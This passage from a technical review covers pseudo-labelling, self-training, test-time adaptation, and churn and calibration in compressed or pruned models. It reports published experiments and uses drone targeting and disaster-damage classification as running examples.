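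Memory is the greater obstacle. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would fit into the 8 gigabytes of a small drone module only at 57% retention or less, where the distilled model's accuracy is somewhere between 0.39 and 0.52. Quantizing a smaller model looks much better. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.737 on CommonsenseQA without pruning or retraining, and 0.727 after quantization to 4 bits, which reduced it to about 3 gigabytes. The test settings may differ between the two studies, and according to the correction notice, scores can vary by several points when the same model is quantized repeatedly. Neither is likely to explain Llama's lead of more than 30 points over the OLMo model at 50% retention, which takes up more than twice as much memory at 16 bits.

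## Other experiments and theory on models that label their own data

The teacher in the Army-funded experiment never changed, so the student could copy its mistakes but further training did not multiply them. In pseudo-labelling, the model supplies the labels for its own next round of training, and a mistake can spread. The usual procedure is:

1. Train a model on the few labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled ones.
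3. Keep each prediction whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 95%, and treat it as a true label.
4. Retrain the model on the real labels and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2 with the retrained model.

Suppose a unit has 1,000 unlabelled drone images, showing 600 trucks, 300 tanks and 100 self-propelled guns. Its labelled images include hardly any guns, and the first model takes many of the guns for tanks with 97% confidence. Three rounds might go like this:

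| Round | Trucks kept as "truck" | Tanks kept as "tank" | Guns kept as "tank" | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 40 | 90% |
| 2 | 450 | 170 | 80 | 89% |
| 3 | 580 | 275 | 95 | 90% |

Retraining on 40 guns labelled "tank" raises the "tank" score for every image that resembles them. Guns that the first model called tanks with only 80% confidence then pass the threshold in the second round. By the third round, the model has accepted 95 of the 100 guns as tanks. The unit sees more images pass the threshold each time, which looks like progress. Even someone who knew the overall accuracy of the kept labels would see it stay at about 90%, because there are few guns.

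The confidence threshold can be fixed, as in the widely used FixMatch, or it can vary by class or adjust during training, as in the later FlexMatch and FreeMatch. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) notes that such thresholds work in practice but have only a heuristic justification, and that calibration gets worse under distribution shift. A threshold below 97% would not have excluded any of the first 40 guns.

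### Confirmation bias

Researchers call this problem confirmation bias. An early study of it, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019), describes a network that overfits to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, becomes more confident in them and then becomes hard to correct. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images and 52.4% with 500. With 500, the network's confidence in its wrong answers also rose sharply during training. Training on the 500 labels alone gave an error of 43.6%, so the pseudo-labels probably did harm, although the labels-only run used stronger image augmentation and different test images.

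Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, greatly reduced the error with 500 labels, to 32.1%. When Arazo and colleagues also put at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100, the error fell to 13.7%. The few real labels, repeated often, seem to keep the pseudo-labels from dominating training.

Arazo and colleagues used the model's full probabilities as pseudo-labels. Training a model on its own current probabilities would by itself leave it unchanged, but their loss also included a term that lowers entropy and so pushes each pseudo-label towards a single class. Another term kept the network from putting every image in the same class by assuming that all classes are equally common. That is true of CIFAR-10, but few buildings in the Florida and Missouri drone exercise had any damage, so the same assumption there would push a model to label undamaged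 buildings as damaged.

Small networks may be more vulnerable. With 500 labels and both remedies, a network of 1.5 million parameters still had an error of 29.5%, while networks of 3 million and 11 million had errors of about 14%. The three networks differ in design as well as size, and further regularization reduced the smallest network's error to 10.9%.

A 2026 experiment on photographs of clouds found a less obvious cost. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, trained a classifier on between 100 and 3,999 labelled images, let it label the rest of a 10,000-image collection, and kept predictions with at least 95% confidence. They then trained it further on the real and machine labels together. A control model received the same number of extra training steps on the real labels only. The last column shows how the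 pseudo-labelled model's test accuracy compared with the control's, averaged over five runs:

| Labelled images | Share of the rest accepted | Accuracy of accepted labels | Mean confidence in them | Difference from control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.5% | 94.6% | 98.4% | −0.33 |
| 299 | 43.9% | 97.4% | 98.6% | −0.65 |
| 500 | 53.9% | 96.6% | 98.9% | −0.36 |
| 1,000 | 57.9% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 0.00 |
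| 2,001 | 63.1% | 97.3% | 99.1% | +0.12 |
| 3,999 | 66.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% | −0.18 |

The pseudo-labels were mostly right, but they did not help. The threshold let through too many clear skies, which the model could already recognise, and too few mixed skies, which were harder for it. *CoVar* (2026) reports a similar bias towards common and easy classes in other work on pseudo-labels. For a damage classifier, this would mean thousands more examples of intact roofs and very few of partly collapsed ones. The accepted labels were also overconfident in every row, by 1 to 4 points on average. This gap is small, but the unlabelled images came from the same collection as the labelled ones.

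### When self-training should work

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that self-training can reach high accuracy if the data have a property called expansion. Expansion means that any small group of images within a class grows by some factor greater than 1 when all the images that look nearly the same are added to it, so the class is connected rather than split into isolated clusters. If the model mislabels a few images of guns, those images have close neighbours that it labels correctly, and training it to give similar images the same label can correct the errors. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) explains that the classes must also be separated from one another, or the same process will spread labels from one class to another.

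All this depends on the accuracy of the starting model. If it mislabels most of the guns, as in the example above, the neighbours' labels will match but be wrong, and the process will spread the error. According to *SPA++* (2025), self-training requires accurate initial predictions and unlabelled data with the same distribution as the labelled data.

A gradual change can relax the second requirement. For example, a sensor might take one heat reading per vehicle, with trucks reading between −1 and 1 and tanks between 3 and 5, and the model draws its boundary at 2. If warmer weather raises every reading by 1, trucks read 0 to 2 and tanks 4 to 6. The old boundary still separates them, so the pseudo-labels are right, and retraining moves the boundary to 3. The model can adapt to further rises of 1 in the same way. But if the original readings rise by 3 at once, trucks read 2 to 4 and the model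 confidently labels them all as tanks, because a reading of 4 used to be typical of a tank. Retraining on those labels reinforces the error. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) builds on this idea by labelling data in small batches and updating the model between them, so that errors from labelling everything in one pass do not accumulate.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation*, discuss a theorem from earlier research that covers a similar case. Two classes form bell-shaped clusters around the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and both clusters move by the same amount $\Delta$. What matters is how far they move along the line that joins them:

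$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta^{\top}(\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\lVert\mu_2-\mu_1\rVert^2}$$

In the heat example, the sudden rise gives an α of 3 × 4 ÷ 16, or 0.75. When α is large enough, the old model is almost always wrong in one region of the new data. A move at right angles to the line has an α of 0 and creates no such region. Wang and colleagues point out that real shifts rarely move all classes equally. They also note that most methods filter their pseudo-labels, while the theorem assumes that the model trains on all of them.

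They then derive a bound for filtered pseudo-labels. If the threshold is τ, and the model's confidence in a kept answer exceeds the true probability that it is right by at most β, the chance that a kept label is wrong is at most

$$1 - \tau + \beta$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a β of 0.10, at most 15% of the kept labels are wrong, which training can usually tolerate. With a β of 0.50, the limit is 55%, which makes the guarantee useless. But measuring β, the model's worst overconfidence on the new data, requires labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without some assumption of this kind, no method can certify pseudo-labels from unlabelled data alone. Their own method checks that similar examples receive the same label, which can remove isolated errors but can't reveal a whole vehicle type that the model gets wrong.

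A new disaster can break almost all of these assumptions. The images come from a different distribution, and even the best of CLARKE's candidate models was far from reliable on unseen disasters, so the starting model may be wrong about most examples of some damage classes. An earthquake also changes the scene suddenly, so the model has no intermediate stages to adapt to. In a war, inflatable tanks break the assumption that classes are well separated, because their makers design them to look like real ones. Self-training is easier to justify when the change is slow, such as a change of season or wear on a camera.

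Wrong labels limit adaptation even where it works. *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025), from the University of Stuttgart, simulated pseudo-labels of different quality and found a substantial gap between current methods and what perfect pseudo-labels would allow. Cross-entropy gave the best results when the labels were nearly perfect, but a contrastive loss, which trains a model on which examples belong together, was less affected by errors.

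### Models that adapt on the device

A drone could also adapt while it flies, without storing any pseudo-labels. In the Tent method, the model makes predictions on a batch of new images, and the software computes their average entropy. It then adjusts the model slightly to lower the entropy, and repeats this for the next batch. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), Tent changes only the parameters of the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Changing so few parameters suits an edge device.

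However, a model can easily lower entropy without learning anything. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model can scale up its raw scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which raises confidence in the top answer by 20 percentage points without changing the answer. The model can also drift towards giving the same answer to every input.

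*CAMA* (2026) includes a short proof of how the second failure develops. If a model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, and the average entropy is $L$ nats, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-L}$. This minimum is 90% at an entropy of 0.1 and 99% at 0.01. Each step that lowers the entropy also widens the top class's lead, so the process does not correct itself. The condition is strict, but consecutive frames of the same undamaged road could easily meet it. The model might then be more likely to predict "no damage" on the next street.

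Overconfidence can appear well before a complete collapse. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent adapted a model to CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial noise, and the model's calibration error tripled. The error rose steadily throughout the updates, even though the type of noise never changed. *ZeroSiam* adds that weaker starting models are more likely to collapse because their entropy is a less reliable guide. This suggests that heavily compressed models may also be at greater risk, although its example is a small model, not a compressed one.

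One safeguard, used in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), is to ignore images with high entropy and favour solutions that remain stable when the parameters change slightly. Another, SHOT, rewards the model for using many different classes across a batch, but this could itself do damage when a batch really contains only one class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which concerns medical images, notes that methods that discard unreliable samples need settings chosen for each dataset and model. A crew without labels has no good way to choose these settings. The safest course may be to freeze the model during a mission, or at least to keep the original on the device so the crew can restore it.

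### Experiments in favour of self-labelling

A model's own outputs can be quite safe to use when they do not serve as labels. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) had language models write the sample inputs used to compress them. Each model started from only the start-of-text marker and produced 128 samples of 2,048 word fragments each. The researchers used these samples to calibrate two 4-bit quantization methods and two methods that prune half the weights. They tested five models and compared the results with those from calibrating on real web text, encyclopedia articles, text by a larger model and random word fragments.

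The self-written text did at least as well as the other artificial texts in 17 of 20 comparisons. Gemma 2B averaged 60.7% on standard tasks before compression. After quantization with GPTQ, it scored 59.9% with its own text and 58.7% with web text. For the two largest models, real text was usually slightly better. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 66.1% with its own text and 66.9% with web text.

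Confirmation bias is much less of a concern here because the compression software uses the text only to see which signals in the network are large, and a false sentence works about as well as a true one for that. Quantization was also not very sensitive to the choice of text, and Gemma scored 57.9% even with random word fragments. Pruning was more sensitive. For one method, results with the best and worst text differed by 7.5 points.

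However, average scores can hide serious losses. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. With self-written text as the sample, the model kept 84% of its original score on everyday reasoning but only 26% on programming and 19% on mathematics. An equal mixture of four kinds of real text raised the programming and mathematics figures to 52% and 38%. When the researchers prompted the model to write all four kinds itself and filtered the results, it kept 47% and 39%. Self-written samples can therefore work under heavy pruning if someone knows which abilities the mission needs and asks for text that covers them. Neither study measured the models' confidence.

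The best evidence that machine labels can replace human ones comes from particle physics. In *Leveraging Industrial Foundation Models at the Edge of Particle Physics Detectors*, Ancone, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed networks of about 10,000 parameters that could run on a reprogrammable chip beside a detector. Their teacher was TimesFM, a 231-million-parameter Google model trained on a huge collection of time series. They adapted it to unlabelled detector signals, fitted its final layer on a small labelled share, and then used it to label all the training signals for the small student networks.

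On the task of telling two kinds of particle apart, a student whose teacher was trained with 1% of the labels did better than an identical network trained directly on all of them. On the other task, distillation cut the error by about 24% with 1% of the labels and by 4.4% with 10%, but brought no gain with all of them. A field unit with a few labels and many unlabelled recordings would want to do something similar. But the signals were all simulated, and the training and test data came from the same kind of simulation. The result for the distilled student in the first task also comes from a single run. The labels came from a much larger model with broad earlier training, so the result is little evidence of how well a small model would label data for itself.

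### Pruning and noisy labels

Some pseudo-labels may be wrong, so it matters how a pruned network responds to wrong labels. In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) randomly scrambled a share of the training labels, trained networks of many sizes, and repeatedly removed the 20% of weights closest to zero. For each network, they picked the pruned version with the lowest test error.

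On artificial data with known class probabilities, the best pruned networks were almost perfectly calibrated, while the full ones were overconfident. A small network can't memorise the scrambled labels as a large one can, so it learns only the general pattern. On real images, the pruned networks were less well calibrated against the true labels than the full ones, with an ECE of 0.114 compared with 0.052 on handwritten digits and 0.122 compared with 0.101 on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks were underconfident, and the full ones were overconfident.

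The pruned networks were probably underconfident because they had learned the noise rate. If someone scrambles 20% of the labels among ten classes, about 82% are still correct. A network that fits these labels perfectly gives about 82% confidence even to a digit it always gets right. Arora and colleagues confirmed that the pruned networks were well calibrated to test data with similarly scrambled labels. Underconfidence is usually the safer fault in the field, since it sends more answers to an analyst.

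Pruning probably doesn't protect against errors in pseudo-labels as it does against random label errors. Random errors have no pattern, so a small network can't fit them. But if the model that produces the pseudo-labels consistently mistakes self-propelled guns for tanks, that error is a simple pattern that a pruned network can easily learn.

### Alternatives to self-labelling

A unit with a little expert time could use it to label the images on which the model is least confident, which is known as active learning. Bou Dagher and colleagues also tested this, by repeatedly revealing the true labels of such images. In the first round, mixed skies were about six times as common among the chosen images as in the unlabelled pool. With 1,000 labels, the F1 score for mixed skies was 0.497, compared with 0.394 when the labelled images were chosen at random, and with 3,999 labels it was 0.511 compared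 with 0.376. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and with 299 or 500 labels it was about a point lower than with random selection. Active learning may therefore suit a task in which one rare class matters most, such as finding collapsed houses, but this evidence suggests that it needs more than a few hundred labels to help. Because it selects images on which the model is unsure, it would also miss guns that the model confidently misclassifies as tanks.

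Synthetic data avoid that weakness because the simulator labels each image with the vehicle it was set to draw. It can also produce any number of images of rare vehicles. The images may be unrealistic, however, as simulated radar data often are, and checking their realism still takes some labelled images from the field. Ancone and colleagues consider tests on real particle beams essential before anyone relies on their networks.

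In a third approach, the machine labels everything and people check some of the labels. Latent AI's commercial tool, *Latent Assisted Label*, flags low-confidence results for expert review. The company says the tool works offline and links it to the company's selection in a US Army competition, but gives no error rates. Reviewing only low-confidence labels can miss errors made with high confidence. In the 1,000-image example, an expert who saw only predictions below 95% confidence would never see the first 40 mislabelled guns. Checking ten of the 100 accepted "tank" labels at random would leave a less than 1% chance of missing all 40.

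*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) formalises random checking by using a random sample of labelled cases to decide which machine labels to accept, so that the expected share of false ones stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee does not cover distribution shift. In a test with artificially brightened photographs, the share of false labels stayed close to the limit, and the method accepted fewer correct labels as the change became more severe. Losing correct labels is better than accepting false ones, but brightness is a mild test compared with an unfamiliar type of vehicle. For a unit that can label 100 cases, the best first use of those labels seems to be a random check of confident predictions, followed by active learning if the check goes well.

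### Experiments with hidden labels

Most of these researchers hid many of the labels in a labelled collection, then used them to score the result. This made it possible to calculate that 94.6% of one model's pseudo-labels were right. The extra labels also often helped the researchers in ways that a field unit could not copy. Arazo and colleagues studied their settings on 5,000 labelled validation images, ten times the 500 that the network learned from. Ancone and colleagues used true labels to decide which version of each student to keep, and Arora and colleagues chose their best pruned networks by test error. Bou Dagher and colleagues fixed the training schedule in advance, used no validation labels and found no consistent benefit from pseudo-labels. Their experiment differs from the others in many ways, but it is the closest to what a unit with 100 labels could do.

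When no labels are held back for testing, a model can be judged only by its own confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a biased detector's output can closely match its own pseudo-labels while both are wrong.

Hiding labels at random also makes the unlabelled data resemble the labelled data, whereas data from a new theatre or disaster differs from it. The cloud experiment gives an idea of how much this can matter. Based on the combined accuracies of its accepted and rejected predictions, the model trained on 100 labels correctly classified roughly 76% of the unlabelled pool, but it managed only 63.5% on the separate test set. With 3,999 labels, the figures were about 89% and 73%. Accuracy was lower on the test set even though both sets contained the same seven types of sky and involved no deliberate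 camouflage.

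## Comparisons of compressed models with their originals, item by item

Even with a labelled test set, a single accuracy figure can hide large changes in a model's behaviour. Suppose an original and a compressed model classify the same 1,000 drone images:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 790 | 60 |
| **Original wrong** | 55 | 95 |

Of 1,000 images, the original model gets 850 right and the compressed model 845. The compressed model gets 60 images wrong that the original got right, and 55 right that the original got wrong. These changes almost cancel, so accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Churn, the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong, is 115 of 1,000, or 11.5%.

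Churn matters when some errors are more serious than others, when a crew has learned where the original tends to fail, or when an organisation approves the compressed model based on tests of the original. It is not harmful in itself. If every error were equally serious, a crew that had never used the original would do about equally well with either model.

### Rare and difficult images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained groups of 30 image classifiers at several levels of pruning. For each test image, they compared the most common answer in the pruned group with the most common answer in the unpruned group, which requires no labels. They also used labels to count the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. These are the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000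 classes:

| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit quantization (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

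Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than two points but affected more than a third of the classes. Some classes did better than average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

The smallest figures in the table are probably mostly noise. A test at the 5% significance level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. Quantization to 16 bits hardly changes the weights, so most of its 2,019 changed answers probably come from random differences between separately trained groups of networks. With heavy pruning, the test flags far more than 50 classes, and far more than 2,019 answers change.

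The images whose answers changed after compression were also hard for the original networks, which got 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. In one study, 85 participants judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. Telling a tank from a self-propelled gun requires such a distinction. But 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the apparent damage from compression is on images with no clear right answer.

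In a follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond people in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks misclassified men as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves overall performance by sacrificing accuracy on rare groups.

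Their figures are more mixed than that. The false-positive rate for men rose only from 0.9% to about 1.4%. The share of blond people the networks missed rose more for women (from 19% to 27%) than for men (from 63% to 68%). The clearest harm was to older men, whose overall error rate rose by 49%, twice the average increase.

Low-precision object detectors can also lose accuracy unevenly, which is a problem for a search team if the larger losses are in detecting people. *MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) reports that quantization to between 3 and 6 bits reduced mean average precision by 15–18% for people but only 4–6% for helmets.

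### Churn in 1,707 published comparisons

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered public question-by-question results for quantized language models and their originals. The 1,707 comparisons each cover one pair of models on one test, and the models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Median churn, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. If accuracy fell in a comparison with both median values, about 7.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right.

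In 145 comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the quantized model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

Median churn was lower in newer models. It was 13.7% in 1,398 comparisons of models that volunteers had quantized, mostly from 2023, and 4.8% in 309 comparisons of Llama 3.1 versions from the software companies Neural Magic and Red Hat. But median net change fell by nearly the same factor, so median churn was about 5.2 times median net change in both groups.

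People chose to publish these results, so they do not show how quantization behaves on average. Singh required identical prompts for both models but not identical versions of the testing software, so some of the churn may come from the scoring. In a separate check, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text raised an unchanged model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%.

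### The choice between GPTQ and AWQ

After choosing 4-bit precision, a developer must still choose a quantization method. GPTQ rounds the weights in steps and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, while AWQ protects the weights that handle the largest signals. Both need a quantization calibration set, and Singh tested whether a new sample of text could change which method performed better.

The experiment covered four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two tests, MMLU and GSM8K, the latter of school mathematics. Singh quantized each model five times with each method. Each time, Singh gave both methods the same 128 passages, drawn at random from one collection of web text.

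In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method depended on the sample. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, GPTQ averaged 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%, but GPTQ's score varied by 4.8 points between samples and AWQ's by 3.5, far more than the 0.6-point gap between their averages. Churn between the two versions was 17.7%, but they gave different answers to 28.7% of the questions, because two wrong answers can also differ.

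The mathematics results are the weaker evidence because the test had only 1,000 questions and three of the four average gaps were no more than 1.25 standard errors. On MMLU, where the ranking reversed for two of the four models, the choice of sample affected accuracy more than the choice of questions did. Large gaps can also persist when the sample changes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, the methods were 9.7 points apart, and the same one scored higher all five times.

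The result is compatible with the small effect that Williams and colleagues found when they changed the text used for quantization, because a change of even two points is enough to reverse the ranking of methods that are half a point apart. A published ranking may therefore not hold for the compressed file that a team plans to install, so the team should test that exact file.

### Sixteen claims of equivalence

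Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, or nearly as well. The 16 eligible claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None included an equivalence margin, the largest accuracy difference that the developer decides before the test to accept. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible", and six gave a figure that the developers had measured afterwards.

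The main weakness in the 16 sources was incomplete reporting by the developers rather than the size of their tests. No source released question-by-question results for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders could not calculate the churn. Five reported too little for any numerical check. Singh estimates that ten of the other 11 used enough questions for an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, and that one was borderline.

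The sample is small, and Singh does not call any of the claims false. But the missing results for a test of a few thousand questions would take up only a few megabytes, so a defence ministry or emergency agency could reasonably demand them from a supplier.

### Losses by type of ability

An average can also hide the loss of a whole ability. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. The table gives the percentage of the original's score that compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept:

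| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (50% pruning) | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 100.7 |
| SparseGPT (50% pruning) | 85.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 | 100.9 |
| AWQ (4-bit quantization) | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| GPTQ (4-bit quantization) | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| Minitron-Width (pruning and distillation) | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 | 84.2 |

Quantization preserved far more performance than pruning did, but the quantized models still lost 13% to 19% of their reasoning score. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

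The pruning figures understate the damage because they include points that a model could earn by guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, Wanda lowered the score from 61.4% to 40.6%. The pruned model kept 66% of the original score but only 43% of the original's lead over guessing. One of the three reasoning tests is also multiple choice. The pruned model scored 23% on it, which is no better than guessing but is still 70% of the original score. On the other two, where it had to write out a solution, it kept about a quarter of the original score.

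The damage also depends on the model and the text used for pruning. After the same Wanda pruning, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90% of its knowledge score and 79% of its reasoning score. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama with SparseGPT using mathematics and science questions instead of general web text, its GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%.

Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, safety did not follow performance (rank correlation −0.04). The safety score covers resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless ones. Compressing Llama with GPTQ preserved almost all of its knowledge but lowered its safety score by 16%. Wanda destroyed most of Llama's reasoning ability but left its safety score intact. With so few cases, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but a test of knowledge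 cannot replace a test of safety. This matters more for a handheld assistant that answers questions than for a drone's image classifier, which does not take requests.

### Smaller models from the same family

Developers often replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family instead of compressing it. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models are trust-equivalent, meaning that both rely on the same parts of the input and have the same relationship between confidence and accuracy. Their main comparison used the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained these separately, so the results are only indirect evidence about compression.

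Rai and colleagues estimated which three words most influenced each model's answer, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both lists. Sharing one word out of three gives 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The overlap between the largest and smallest models averaged 0.18 to 0.19 with one estimation method, LIME, and 0.26 to 0.34 with another, SHAP. When the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence, it gave an average of 99% on both tasks, but its accuracy was 85% on one and 89% on the other. The largest model's stated confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy.

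The low overlap is hard to interpret because the two estimation methods give different results, and Rai and colleagues report no figure for two separately trained models of the same size. The study includes one distilled model, DistilBERT. Measured with LIME, its overlap with BERT-base was 0.45 and 0.52 on the two tasks, slightly lower than for BERT-Medium, another small model in the family. In this one case, distillation did not make the smaller model rely on more of the same words as BERT-base.

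Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, provide a same-size comparison for a related measure, the overlap between two models' errors. They trained image classifiers small enough for edge devices, again separately. Two copies of the smallest network had an overlap of 0.70, while the smallest and largest had 0.35. Much of this drop was unavoidable because the smallest network made more than twice as many errors as the largest. Even if it had repeated all of the largest network's errors, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.42. The smallest network had 10% accuracy on its five hardest classes, compared with 53% for the largest.

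### A pruned intrusion detector

Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned a small network that classifies the traffic of internet-connected devices as normal or as one of 33 types of attack. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2% and halved macro F1, from 0.542 to 0.271. Recognition became much worse for half of the 34 classes. In one of the five networks tested, recognition of one type of flooding attack fell from 68% to zero.

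The drop in accuracy would have warned a tester that something was wrong. But a tester who measured only how well the network separated attacks from normal traffic would have seen a slight improvement in F1, from 0.969 to 0.972. The pruned network let 0.9% of attacks pass as normal, down from 4.4%, while also raising false alarms on 82% of normal traffic, up from 32%. Operators who receive that many false alarms are likely to ignore them.

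The cause was the network's small first layer, which has 192 weights in 64 filters. Pruning left 38 of those weights, so almost half the filters received no input. When Biswas left this layer intact and pruned the rest as before, macro F1 was 0.529. Two other types of network, pruned to a similar number of weights or fewer, lost at most 0.096. The number of weights removed therefore predicted the loss poorly.

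A repair that needs no labels also worked fairly well. The first normalization layer held incorrect averages after pruning and retraining. Recomputing them from unlabelled training data brought macro F1 to within 0.039 of the original without changing any weights. Unlike Tent, this method does not push the network towards more confident answers. But it needs data similar to the training data, which a unit in a new area may not have.

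### Mission costs and unlabelled data

In the example of 1,000 drone images, suppose the 60 lost answers are tanks that the compressed model labels as trucks, and the 55 gained answers are trucks that the original labelled as tanks. A crew defending a road might find the compressed model much worse, while a crew worried about firing on supply trucks might prefer it. Accuracy and churn would be the same for both crews because both measures weight every image equally.

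Tests of military models have the same limitation. *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (2026) describes a pruned threat detector with an F1 score of 0.99 for drones. The detector scored slightly lower when it had to distinguish three classes, partly because it sometimes mistook one threat for another. The score does not show whether such a mistake would lead a crew to choose the wrong response, so someone who knows the mission has to judge how serious each kind of error is.

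Testers can count how many answers compression has changed even when the data is unlabelled. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The best predictor of changed word choices was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. For example, if the original model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the compressed model gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the total variation is 0.10. When total variation averaged 0.10 over a text, roughly 10% of the word choices had changed.

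KL divergence, which self-distillation minimises, was a less reliable guide when Felicio compared results across different models and texts. Neither measure shows whether a change is for better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) found that on programming tests, a prompt's KL divergence did not separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

Disagreement between models can help a unit decide which data to label. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether disagreement between two quantized copies of a model can be used to identify individual wrong answers. A device may not have enough memory to run both copies, but a unit could compare the original and compressed models on a larger computer before a mission.

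If a compressed model and its original agree on 870 of 1,000 unlabelled images, an expert has to label only the other 130 to learn which model is more accurate on the full 1,000 and by how much. On the 870, the models are either both right or both wrong, so these images do not affect the difference in accuracy. They do affect each model's accuracy, however. If both models mistake every inflatable tank for a real one, all of those errors will be among the 870 images that the expert does not label.

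## Measurements of confidence after compression

Compression sometimes makes a model overconfident. Most of the quantized models below became worse calibrated, while image classifiers that were pruned and then retrained on labelled data became better calibrated. The Army-funded experiment reported only entropy, which loosely bounds confidence. Most of the studies compare confidence with accuracy directly, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

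### Confidence in lost answers

The most worrying figures concern answers that compression turned from right to wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and did not retrain them afterwards. The main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short factual questions grouped by how well known their subjects are. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B under three mild forms of compression:

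| Compression | Previously correct answers lost | Median confidence in the new wrong answer: little-known subjects | Medium | Well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 22.6% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The 22% to 35% range applies only to this model and these settings. Across all three models, the mildest version of each method lost between 7.5% and 56.5% of previously correct answers.

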